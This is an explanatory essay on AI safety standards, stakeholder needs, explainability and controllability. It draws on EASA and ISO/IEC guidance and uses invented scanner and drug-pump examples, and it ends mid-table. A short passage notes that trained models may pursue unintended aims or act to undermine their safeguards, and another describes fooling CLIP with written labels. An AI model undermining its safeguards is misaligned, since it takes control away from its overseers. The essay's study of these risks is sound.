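# Safety Standards for AI Systems: What Each Party Needs, and What Controllability, Debuggability, Legal Compliance and Explainability Contribute

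## What makes an AI system safe, and who has a stake in it

AI safety is the effort to prevent or limit the harm that AI systems cause. It includes research on how AI models behave, the engineering of products that contain them, and government rules for both. Nearly everyone with a stake in a system wants it to be safe, including the company that builds it, the hospital or bank that buys it, the staff who work with it, and the authority that supervises them all. But they need different things before they will call it safe, and they often mean different things by the word. Researchers in explainable AI, a field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, hold that explanations can help all of these parties. How far this is true depends on the kind of safety and the kind of explanation.

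### Why trained models are opaque

The demand for explanations comes from the way developers now build AI systems. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that turns an input into an output, and another programmer can read it. Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. Programmers choose the number of layers, how the units connect and how to score errors. An automated training procedure then adjusts the connection strengths, called parameters, until the network does well on many examples. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, distinguish the architecture that programmers specify from the structure that emerges in training. The emergent structure governs what the system does. A developer can print all of its billions of parameters and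 still not know how they combine to produce an answer.

Their example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Researchers found that they could fool it by sticking a written label on an object. When they attached the word "phone" to an apple, CLIP identified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness. Researchers discovered the cause only when they looked inside the network and found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. CLIP did no damage, but Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine the same weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

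Opacity in their sense is a lack of knowledge about whatever parts of a system matter for a given person's purposes, so it is relative. A system can be more opaque to a doctor than to the engineer who trained it, and it can become less opaque as people learn more about it. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, describes a further difficulty that better inspection of the network would not fix. People often deploy AI for purposes they have never spelled out, so the specification that developers work from differs from what those people want, and engineers cannot test the unstated requirements.

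### Freedom from unacceptable risk

Safety engineers had a working definition of safety well before neural networks became common. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) define it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values.

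Under this definition, a safe product can still hurt someone. The guide says people often misunderstand safety as protection from every hazard, and it recommends that drafters avoid the word where it adds nothing. For example, it prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", which may sound like a promise that the wearer won't be hurt.

Habli carries the definition over to AI almost unchanged, as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" matters because a model has no level of risk until someone puts it in a setting, with other software, particular staff and particular pressures, such as a shortage of doctors that may lead a hospital to rely on a diagnostic tool. "Unacceptable" matters as much, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on who is asked and what it is compared with. Habli regards this as a social question that calculation cannot settle,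 and wants the people who would bear the risk, or representatives they trust, to help answer it. Risk is also harder to estimate than the formula suggests. The developer of a general-purpose model may deliberately avoid naming a purpose, and a hospital that adapts the model to a specific use often has too little access to it and its training data to say how likely harm is.

Some safety researchers reject the idea of a tolerable level of risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines the goal as eliminating loss across all foreseen states, rather than keeping its probability below a threshold. Nancy Leveson, a founding figure of system safety engineering, criticizes the probability estimates themselves in a column for Communications of the ACM. She has examined hundreds of accident reports, and in virtually every case a probabilistic assessment had indicated that the accident could not or would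 not happen.

The disagreement over goals is smaller than it appears, because ISO/IEC's guide also tells designers to remove hazards first, add guards where they cannot, and rely on warnings last. The tolerable level of risk tells them when they can stop. Leveson's objection is harder to answer, and it applies more strongly to trained networks than to the machinery for which engineers developed these methods. A risk figure for an AI system is best used to compare options systematically, since it is seldom a measurement in the way a relay's failure rate is.

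### Harms of a newer kind

People also disagree about which harms to count. Kästner and Crook note that no definition of a safe AI system holds across all domains, although people usually connect safety with avoiding physical and psychological harm. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the term has broadened. It now covers more kinds of harm, including discrimination, the erosion of democratic institutions and the loss of human control over very capable systems. It also covers effects milder than injury and trauma, such as anxiety or dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether this change is good or bad overall. One benefit they see is that developers now have to state which harms they mean when they argue that a system is safe. A drawback is that research communities keep arguing over whose concerns come first.

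The most distinctive added concern is that a system may pursue aims nobody intended. Training rewards what a computer can score, which is only a proxy for what the designers want. A network can learn to maximize the score itself, or learn a goal that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one in new circumstances. Leading developers now include this possibility in their safety policies. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's framework, which lists as a research category the ability and propensity of a model "to act to undermine safeguards placed on it".

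*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. The field should not be limited to catastrophes from future systems or to the methods of safety engineering. The paper argues this partly on the grounds that different harms can share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so it makes little sense to give the two problems to separate disciplines. A critic might object that a wide definition draws effort away from preventing the worst outcomes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that priority for work on catastrophes would then have to be justified by the harm the work can be expected to prevent. That seems fair when someone can estimate the harm, but such estimates are missing for unprecedented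 events.

A system that does what its makers intend can still be unsafe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that harm can come from the intention itself, and gives the example of a self-driving car. "Get into the correct lane for the turn" is a functional requirement. A safety requirement would be that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a stated limit. A car could routinely meet the functional requirement while violating the safety requirement.

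So the engineering definition of safety can cover the newer concerns if "harm" is broad enough and unintended aims count as one hazard among others. These concerns differ in how much anyone knows about their likelihood.

### Reliability, security and trustworthiness

Three related terms are often used in place of safety, and reliability is the easiest of them to confuse with it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) lists equating the two among the basic faults of current debate. A reliable system consistently performs as required under stated conditions. Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a chemical plant that is highly reliable because it makes its product without interruption, but unsafe because it pollutes everything around it.

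An invented calculation shows how the two can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that read chest scans. Program A makes 200 errors in every 10,000 scans, all of them false alarms that cost the patient a needless second scan. Program B makes only 10 errors in 10,000, but each is a missed tumour. Count a needless scan as 1 unit of harm and a missed tumour as 500. The expected harm per scan is then:

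- Program A: 200/10,000 × 1 = 0.02 units
- Program B: 10/10,000 × 500 = 0.5 units

Program B fails one-twentieth as often as Program A but carries 25 times the risk. If the hospital will accept no more than 0.1 units per scan, only A is safe. This result depends on the weight of 500, which is a value judgement. A remains safer as long as a missed tumour counts as more than 20 needless scans, and B is safer below that.

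Recent work on reliability has moved some way towards this view. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) ranks a system that fails in expected ways above one that fails rarely but unpredictably. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) counts a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a human. Much therefore depends on what engineers agree to call a failure. If they include every harmful outcome, reliability and safety begin to converge.

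Security concerns attackers, and Khlaaf distinguishes it from safety by what each protects. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from its surroundings. A thief who copies patient records from a scan-reading program breaches its security without making its diagnoses any worse. The two overlap when an attacker alters the scans, because this endangers patients. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes them by intent, treating unintended harm as a matter of safety and deliberate threats as a matter of security.

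Singhal uses the distinction to criticise the leading AI companies. Their frameworks check whether a model stays inside boundaries the company drew, which in Singhal's view makes them in effect security policies. They do not show that society would accept the risk from the whole deployed system. Singhal grants that such boundaries can lower real risk, but argues that a company can keep to them perfectly and still have shown very little about what happens once customers connect the model to their own tools and staff.

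Trustworthiness is the broadest of the three terms. *Update Opacity* (2026) cites an international technical specification that defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way" and lists reliability, privacy, accountability and controllability among its components. Unlike the other two terms, it requires verification. Software that controls a hospital drip and has never given a wrong dose may well be safe. But if it keeps no records and its supplier answers no questions, it is not trustworthy, because nobody outside the supplier has good grounds for relying on it.

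### Three things called a "safety standard"

People who say that a system "meets the safety standard" may be referring to any of three things. One is a risk threshold, the level of risk above which a system counts as unsafe. The hospital's limit of 0.1 units was one such threshold, and some industries use real ones. In an overview of its standard for electronic safety systems, IEC (2022) describes a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years. A protective function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years without changing the severity. That factor falls in the lowest of four "safety integrity levels", which covers risk reductions by factors of 10 to 100. The highest level covers factors of 10,000 to 100,000.

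Another is a published technical standard, a document in which a standards body sets out how to analyse hazards, design and test a product, and keep records. The one IEC was describing, IEC 61508, has adaptations for particular industries, including ISO 26262 for cars. Such documents may contain thresholds, but most of their text describes methods.

The third is a legal requirement, which binds whether or not anyone has put a number on the risk. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its capacities and limits and can intervene in its operation. It fixes no rate of accidents. (The Act has its own definition of a "safety component" as well, which decides how the law treats some products.)

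These meanings are easy to confuse because in practice each depends on the others. According to IEC, regulators treat international standards as accepted good practice, and Fearnley and Habli observe that compliance with a standard often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. That can work well when the standard reflects long experience with similar machines, but the links are weaker for AI. California requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, but the developers set the thresholds in those frameworks. In Singhal's account, Meta commits to proceeding only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. A company could therefore comply fully with the law without anyone else having agreed to the level of risk.

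### The people involved

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, went through more than 100 publications to find out who wants AI systems to be explainable and why. They sort the people concerned into five classes. A hospital's scan-reading program shows all of them at once:

- **Developers** design, program and build the system, here the company that trained the network.
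- **Deployers** decide where to put a system to work, such as the manager who introduces the program in the hospital.
- **Users** operate the system or take its output into account, as the radiologist does.
- **Affected parties** are those whom the output touches, whether they know about it or not. The patient is one.
- **Regulators** set the legal and ethical rules for everyone else, and watch over how they deal with the system and with each other.

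One person can belong to several classes, and novice and expert developers may want different things. Langer and colleagues also warn that their list rests mostly on work by computer scientists and may leave someone out. The division is still useful because a property can matter a great deal to one class and hardly at all to another. For example, a developer wants to find the fault in a program, whereas a patient may care mainly about whether it treats people like her fairly.

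The AI Act defines the parties differently. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" uses a system under their own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. A radiologist in private practice who buys a scan-reading program is a deployer in EU law, although Langer and colleagues would also call her a user. A radiologist employed by a hospital is a user in their scheme, and the hospital is the deployer under both definitions. Below, "deployer" means the person or organisation that decides to put a system to use, except in discussions of EU law.

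### Forms of explainability

Explainability is the degree to which people can be given information that lets them understand a system or its outputs. Langer and colleagues treat understanding as the link between explanations and their benefits. A method supplies information, a person comes to understand something from it, and only then can that person judge or improve the system. On this account, a technically correct explanation achieves nothing if its reader cannot follow it.

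The most direct route is to use a model simple enough to read. For example, a doctor using a scoring sheet that adds points for age, blood pressure and smoking can see why a patient scored seven and check the sum. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models like this rather than on opaque ones explained after the fact. Her advice is hard to apply to tasks that no readable model can currently do, such as holding a conversation or writing a long computer program.

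A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's output, without changing the model. LIME, for example, builds a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case, to show which features of the input mattered most. Kästner and Crook report that it has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have altered the result. It might tell a rejected loan applicant that the bank's system would have approved the loan if her income had been somewhat higher. That is valuable to her, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such explanations are not necessarily meant to prevent future harm. They may serve fairness, or help a person contest a decision, without making the system safer.

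Post hoc methods also do not reveal how the network gets from input to output, so they give little help in predicting what it will do with new kinds of input. Rudin stated this limit, and Kästner and Crook take it up. In the case of CLIP, a method that highlighted the paper label would have shown correctly that the label mattered, but not why.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply that missing part. They study a trained network much as biologists study an organism: they look for recurring patterns, work out which internal parts perform which function, and then alter those parts to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. The work on CLIP is an example. Kästner and Crook concede that this takes far more time and labour than running a ready-made explanation method, but they believe that better prediction and more precise control justify the effort. They want to explain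 the whole functional structure of a trained model, and they acknowledge that no existing explanation method comes close to doing so on its own.

Language models add a form of explanation that anyone can read without special tools, because they can write out their reasons, either as working before an answer or as a justification afterwards. But these reasons are another output of the same opaque network, and training does not guarantee that they match the process that produced the answer. This match is called faithfulness, and post hoc explanations can lack it too. Under one definition from a US National Science Foundation workshop (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025), a system is safe if it can communicate its expected behaviour, its reasoning and its limitations, and a model that reaches a correct prediction for the wrong reasons is unsafe. The point about wrong reasons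 is a sound warning, since reasoning that happens to work on today's cases may fail on tomorrow's. The communication requirement is too weak, because a system that gave a fluent but mistaken account of itself would seem to meet it.

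## What developers, users, deployers and regulators each need

The five classes of people described above want different things from the same system, and an invented example helps distinguish them. A company trains a neural network to find weapons in X-ray images of hand luggage and sells it to an airport, where the security manager has decided to install it. When the network flags a bag, a screener decides whether to open it. The aviation authority has to approve the scanner. The affected parties are the passengers, many of whom never learn that an AI system examined their bags.

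Suppose the airport screens 40,000 bags a day and four of them contain a weapon. The network flags 95% of the weapons and 2% of the harmless bags, so it raises about 800 false alarms a day and misses a weapon about once every five days. Those figures would interest everyone involved, but they aren't enough to decide whether the scanner is safe.

### Needs by party

Langer and colleagues reviewed the literature and listed 29 needs that explainability might serve, along with the people most likely to care about each. The table below groups the main needs by party and applies them to the scanner.

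| Party | Needs, according to Langer and colleagues | At the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Debuggability, verification, accuracy, robustness | Find out why the network misses a folded knife, retrain it, and confirm that it now finds the knife |
| User | Controllability, calibrated trust, usability, safety | Know how often an alarm is right, and be able to open a bag that the network has cleared |
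| Deployer | Legal compliance, acceptance, trust, safety | Have evidence that the scanner is lawful, and screeners who are willing to work with it |
| Regulator | Accountability, trustworthiness, transparency, fairness | Be able to establish who was at fault when a weapon gets through |
| Affected party | Fairness, ethical conduct, informed consent | Know that an AI system is in use, and that it does not single out people like her |

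For the developer, verification means checking that the system works as intended, and debuggability means being able to find and fix its errors. Langer and colleagues note that many classifiers treat irrelevant parts of an input as relevant. Suppose most of the knives in the company's training images lay in the same type of plastic tray. The network may have learned to detect the tray, and it would still score well on test images from the same source. The developer needs to see what the network responds to and be able to change it, for example by adding images of knives in rucksacks.

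The screener needs her trust in the scanner to match its real performance, which researchers call calibrated trust. People who trust a system too little keep checking and overriding it, while those who trust it too much accept outputs they should question. On the invented figures, only about one alarm in 210 is real. A screener who doesn't know this may decide within a week that the machine is useless and start waving flagged bags through. But only about one cleared bag in 196,000 contains a weapon, so she should open the flagged bags while expecting to find nothing, which is hard to keep doing. A box drawn around the suspicious shape would help by showing her where to look first. She also needs enough control to stop the belt and open a cleared bag, though people disagree about who should have the final say over such systems.

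The security manager, who deploys the scanner, wants the screeners to accept it. Langer and colleagues say the worst outcome for a deployer is that users refuse to use a system that works. Acceptance is an odd thing to count towards safety, since screeners can accept a bad scanner as easily as a good one, particularly if it makes their work easier. The manager's other main need, legal compliance, is more directly related to safety. She bears some responsibility for what she brings into the airport, so she has to check that it is safe and doesn't discriminate.

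The authority wants to know who is to blame when something goes wrong. If a gun gets through, the screener may say that the network cleared the bag, and the company may say that the airport changed the settings. Langer and colleagues point out that a person who acts on an output may have been unable to know it was wrong, so blaming her could overlook what the system contributed. Trustworthiness is harder to turn into a test. The European Commission's expert group on AI required trustworthy systems to be lawful, ethical and robust, but gave no common definition of the word.

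Langer and colleagues list safety as a need of deployers and users, but not of developers or regulators. They list only seven papers for it, compared with more than 70 for trust, 35 for legal compliance, 29 for debuggability and 11 for controllability. These counts reflect what researchers in explainable AI were writing about, and few of the papers tested their claims. Langer and colleagues assigned a need themselves when a paper did not specify whose it was, using what they call "(mostly common-sense) mappings". Their table does not mark which assignments are theirs. The company that trains a weapons scanner also has a stake in its safety, so the assignments are best read as guesses about who cares most.

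*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier division into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists include lawyers, journalists, politicians and critics who want assurance that systems are fair and accountable. Deployers and regulators have no class of their own, and "users" covers everyone involved in a process that an AI system affects. In the paper's example of an insurance company, the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and its clients are all users. At the airport, the screener, the security manager and the passenger would also all be users, though only the manager can send the scanner back. Langer and colleagues' division is more useful for safety because it comes closer to what each person can do about a risk.

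Preece and colleagues add a distinction from software engineering that the longer list obscures. Verification means checking whether the developer built the system right, and validation means checking whether it is the right system. They suggest, "at risk of overgeneralising", that developers and theorists lean towards verification while users and ethicists lean towards validation. The company can verify that its network finds 95% of the guns and steel knives named in the specification. But if smugglers at this airport have switched to ceramic blades, which aren't in the specification, the scanner can pass every test and still be the wrong one to buy. The manager and the authority have to ask whether the specification covers what smugglers now carry, because the company's own tests won't reveal what it omits.

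### From needs to requirements

A list of needs is of limited use until someone can check whether a system meets them. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, tried to make transparency checkable in its standard IEEE 7001-2021. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system, or from its designers, to a particular person. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form that is meaningful to that person. In this standard, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

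The draft names five groups who should receive such information: end users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It leaves out developers and operators because they have to supply the information. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). Each level above 0 requires a specific property, and an assessor only has to decide whether the system demonstrably has it. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already offer or could easily add. They deliberately made the higher levels more demanding than practice at the time, and some required solutions that researchers were still working on.

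The entry levels for two of the groups show how different the demands can be:

- For the public, the design must make it unlikely that anyone mistakes the system for something other than an autonomous system, and it must identify itself at the start of any interaction.
- For certifiers, documents must show how the designer or manufacturer verified and validated the system, and they must include at least a technical specification.

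Higher levels for the public add warnings and information about the data the system collects. Certifiers may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests. If the system learns, they may also need details of what its training data contained and where they came from. For end users, Winfield and colleagues describe a care robot whose owner can ask why it just did something and get a simple answer. At a higher level, she could ask what it would do if she fell.

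The airport could probably meet the entry level for the public with a clear sign on the machine. The draft covers specifying future systems as well as assessing existing ones, so the manager could also state a minimum level for each group in her call for tenders. But the levels measure how much is disclosed, not how well the scanner works, so a scanner could reach level 5 on every scale and still miss half the knives.

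ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a technical specification numbered TS 6254, divides people more finely, setting out objectives for ten groups: users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, the people an AI system affects ("AI subjects"), and authorities. It offers guidance and a catalogue of methods, but no graded scale like IEEE's. It defines explainability relative to "a given human audience", much as Kästner and Crook treat opacity as relative to a person.

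The ISO/IEC introduction gives examples of what different groups want from explanations. Explanations can help developers find and fix bugs, making a system safer and more reliable. They can also help users decide how far to rely on the system and help service providers show that they comply with the law. Policymakers need to understand what explanation methods can and cannot do so that they can write sensible rules about them. ISO/IEC treats safety as a developer's goal and legal compliance as a service provider's, whereas Langer and colleagues assigned both to the deployer. At the airport, the company and the security manager would each need both, but the company has most of the evidence, so the manager depends on what it will show her.

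### Explanations for crews and for investigators

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates two kinds of explainability, based on when and why people need an explanation. One kind serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who study a system before or after it is in use. The other serves the people who work with the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. The paper is non-binding guidance. None of its worked examples is a security scanner, but the division suits one well.

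EASA expects the applicant (the company seeking approval) to list everyone other than end users who needs explanations, such as engineers, authorities and investigators, and to state what each needs. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. The system should also give a confidence level for each output and monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for. EASA treats explanations as an addition to sound training and testing, and considers explainability "impractical" without confidence in the system's performance.

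The applicant should also provide a way to record whatever people will later need to explain the system's behaviour. EASA intends these records to help the organisation that operates the system monitor its daily safety, the applicant look for gradual changes in the inputs, and official investigators reconstruct an accident. For the scanner, this would mean storing each image with the network's output, its confidence and the screener's response. If a gun turned up on board a plane, investigators could then tell whether the network missed it or the screener let it through.

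The objectives for end users mostly concern the demands on their attention. The applicant should decide when an explanation will be available, given the time pressure, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. A system about to lower the landing gear, for example, should inform the crew first, because lowering it changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency the explanation can wait until afterwards, and users should be able to ask for more detail. A pilot who has been trained in how a system works can often explain its behaviour herself. A screener with a few seconds per bag could learn the network's known weaknesses in training, see a box on the image when an alarm sounds, and call up further detail if she stops the belt.

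EASA asks applicants to consider the task, the situation, the user's expertise and her general trust in the system when deciding how detailed an explanation should be. A long explanation distracts her from her work, and a very short one may not tell her enough. EASA observes that someone who trusts the system might accept fewer details, while someone who doesn't might ask for more. This plausibly describes what people will request, but it is a risky guide for designers, because following it would give the least explanation to the people most likely to trust the system too much. For example, a screener who has stopped looking closely most needs a reminder that the network is weak on flat blades.

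In its one-sentence objective on validity, EASA states that the applicant should ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid. EASA describes at some length how to meet the objectives on timing and detail, but not how to meet this one. The gap matters because an explanation can be clear, timely and short enough but still wrong. Suppose the network reacts to a blade beneath a belt buckle, but the box on the screen surrounds only the buckle. The screener finds the buckle, takes it for the cause of the alarm and closes the bag, when she might have searched more thoroughly without an explanation.

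How much explanation an end user needs also depends on how much authority the system has. In EASA's scheme, an aid that leaves the user's job unchanged needs no new kind of explanation, but an assistant that proposes decisions does. If a system acts alone but a person can override it, it must give her enough information to judge when to do so. A fully autonomous system has no end user, so EASA requires no explanation during operation. Engineers and investigators need explanations at every level of authority. An airport that replaced its screeners with an automatic gate would no longer need the box on the screen, but it would still need the records.

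EASA has begun to turn this work into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. That proposal had not appeared as of 10 September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the end user may be remote or absent.

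Regulators need information and expertise before they can judge other parties' evidence. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants what the system should not be used for and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and rare cases. It also suggests asking what documents, test results and expertise the authority itself needs, and what it should leave to an independent assessor. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". For the scanner, the authority would have to ask whether a screener who faces hundreds of false alarms can realistically do the job the company assigns her in its safety argument.

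### People who have no say

The passenger is in the weakest position. Langer and colleagues include informed consent in their list for affected parties, but it means little at an airport, where she can refuse the scanner only by not flying. She has no say in how sensitive it is and doesn't see the test results. She can reasonably ask for fairness, but average figures may hide unfairness. Suppose the network flags half of all bags that contain insulin supplies. Few bags do, so the overall false alarm rate would hardly change, but diabetic travellers would be searched on half their trips.

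Workers can be in a similar position. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift with an AI system that detects people and brakes. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the forklift does not brake. The driver gets no explanation, and neither he nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility must stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy such technology. An imagined case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that EASA's recording requirement would help workers as well as the investigators it mentions. Without a record, the driver may be blamed because he was at the wheel.

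Authorities can ask the public directly. According to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), EASA was preparing a large survey asking how far people accept AI systems that give advice or make decisions in aviation, and whether they think operators must be able to intervene at any moment. The answers could help EASA decide where to set limits, but they would not give an individual passenger a say over the scanner she faces. Preece and colleagues observe that users, among whom they count a company's clients, also generally don't contribute to the research literature, so most of its claims about their needs come from other people.

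### Explanations that help people cheat

Some explanations undermine the system they explain. Langer and colleagues give the example of someone who asks why she scored badly on a staff selection test. The answer might allow people to game the test, which would make it worthless. The stakes are higher at an airport, where the kind of counterfactual explanation that helps a rejected borrower would show a smuggler how to get a knife past the scanner, for example by laying it flat under a laptop.

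Much of what people need to know would be of no use to a smuggler, so refusing all explanations would go too far. The airport can tell a passenger that an AI system flagged her bag because of her hairdryer, and where she can complain. The company, the security manager and the authority need to know which weapons the network tends to miss, and in what positions, and they can keep this confidential. Deciding what to tell screeners is harder. They work better if they know the network's weak points, but a large airport employs hundreds of screeners, and any of them could pass the information on.

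Secrecy also excludes researchers who might find a fault before a smuggler does. If the authority lets the company withhold its failure data from the public, the authority should examine the data itself or appoint independent testers.

How much an explanation helps someone cheat a system depends on what the system relies on. Telling applicants for an accounting job that they will be tested on balancing a set of books encourages them to learn bookkeeping, whereas telling them that certain phrases in a covering letter raise their score encourages them to copy the phrases. Similarly, explaining how a scanner works helps smugglers less if it recognises blades by their shape than if it relies on their contrast with the background, which smugglers can change by repacking. Every detector has blind spots, so some secrecy is reasonable even for a good one. But when a company insists that it can't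 reveal any reason for an alarm without ruining its product, the authority should suspect that the product relies on clues that are easy to alter.

### Needs that conflict

People's needs can also conflict, and not all of them deserve to be met. Langer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is about to crash. The person inside will probably want the car to maximise her own chance of survival, while a pedestrian in its path wants to be spared. They note that favouring the occupant may be neither morally nor legally justifiable. An explanation of the car's decision rule would show both people whom it favours, and one of them would probably object. The explanation could not settle which of them is right, a question that Langer and colleagues answer by looking to the context and to moral and legal considerations.

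At the airport, even a single passenger can have conflicting needs, because she wants both few searches and no weapons on board. If the company made the network more sensitive, it might flag 99% of weapons but also 8% of harmless bags. The airport would then find one more weapon about every six days and carry out 2,400 more needless searches a day, or about 15,000 for each additional weapon. The manager pays for the searches, the screeners do them, and the authority would be held responsible for a gun on a plane, so they are unlikely to choose the same setting. A good explanation of the scanner would make the trade-off clear to all of them, but somebody with a duty to consider both needless searches and missed weapons would still have to choose the setting.

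### When roles overlap or divide

In systems built on general-purpose models, one person often fills several of the roles that the scanner example gives to different people. Suppose the passenger has installed a personal agent on her phone that can read her email, rebook her flights and pay for them. She is its deployer because she decided to use it, and its user because she acts on its output. Under EU law, she would not count as a deployer, because her use is personal. If the agent cancels the wrong ticket, she is also an affected party.

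The needs that Langer and colleagues assign to deployers suit an organisation better than an individual. An airport can demand test results from a supplier, run a trial and train its staff, while a passenger can only accept the terms of service or go without. The passenger needs assurance that the agent is safe and lawful as much as an airport would, but only the company that offers the agent can check.

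The developer's role can also be spread over several firms. Suppose the scanner company started with another firm's general-purpose vision model, trained it further on X-ray images labelled by a third firm, and hired an integrator to connect it to the belt. ISO/IEC's separate groups for platform providers, data providers and system integrators fit this arrangement better than a single class of developers. If the scanner misses folding knives, the cause may be the original model, wrong labels, or the integrator's decision to compress the images to save time, and no firm can check all three alone.

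EASA's guidance on teams of people and AI systems lets an applicant pass work to suppliers but holds the applicant responsible for the result. This gives the airport's authority one company to question. The arrangement works if that company's contracts entitle it to see its suppliers' data and tests. But a firm that sells access to a general-purpose model to thousands of customers on standard terms has little reason to show its training data to a maker of luggage scanners.

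## Controllability and the power to intervene

An airport screener has some control over the scanner if she can stop the belt and open a bag that the network has cleared. Langer and colleagues listed controllability among users' needs, and standards bodies have since defined it more exactly. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines it as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in the system's functioning. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, which can be a machine. Under this definition, an AI system never controls itself. If an engineer adds a separate program that watches a network and can switch it off, ISO/IEC regards the result as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that makes it controllable.

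To be controllable, a system has to show the controller enough of its state for her to control it, and it has to accept and carry out her instructions. A driver, similarly, needs a clear windscreen to see when to brake and working brakes to stop. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, since a hospital or airport gains little by appointing a supervisor who can neither see what the system is doing nor intervene.

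### Control points, transfers and states

An invented example shows how the parts of control work together. An intensive care unit uses an AI system to run a pump that drips a drug into a patient's vein to keep her blood pressure up. A sensor measures the pressure, and the system raises or lowers the dose in response.

A control point is any part of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The pump has a stop button, a dial for the dose and a setting for the maximum dose. The nurse can use the button and the dial, but only the hospital's technicians can change the maximum. In ISO/IEC's terms, a span of control is a set of control points that serves a particular purpose.

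When the nurse takes over from the AI system, the control points pass to her. ISO/IEC calls this a transfer of control and separates it from using the controls, because the system has to give up control and the nurse has to take it before she changes the dose. If the system gives up control before she is ready, nobody is running the pump, and if she believes she has taken over when she hasn't, the system may undo her changes.

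Exercising control also takes time, energy and materials, and can have side effects on the surroundings. For example, a nurse who is setting one patient's dose by hand isn't watching the patient in the next bed. These burdens can discourage people from using the controls they formally have.

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state in which nobody knows whether the system is safe. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because a connection has failed. A pump that is giving a patient too much of a drug is unsafe, and if its buttons have also stopped working, it is out of control.

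The specification recommends that designers define states that last long enough to test and that qualified people can observe. This is easy for "running" and "paused", but much harder for the states that matter most in a trained network. For example, the pump could be responding to a faulty sensor reading as if blood pressure were falling. The designers may never have thought of that state, and the front panel would not show it.

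### When the controller is too late

A pump can satisfy both requirements and still hurt someone, because a person needs time to use her control. Suppose the sensor slips and starts to report a pressure that is far too low. The AI system responds by raising the dose, and after 90 seconds the patient's real pressure is high enough to cause a stroke. The nurse's response might go like this:

| Step | Seconds taken | Seconds since the sensor slipped |
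|---|---|---|
| The pump sounds an alarm | 15 | 15 |
| The nurse reaches the bed | 40 | 55 |
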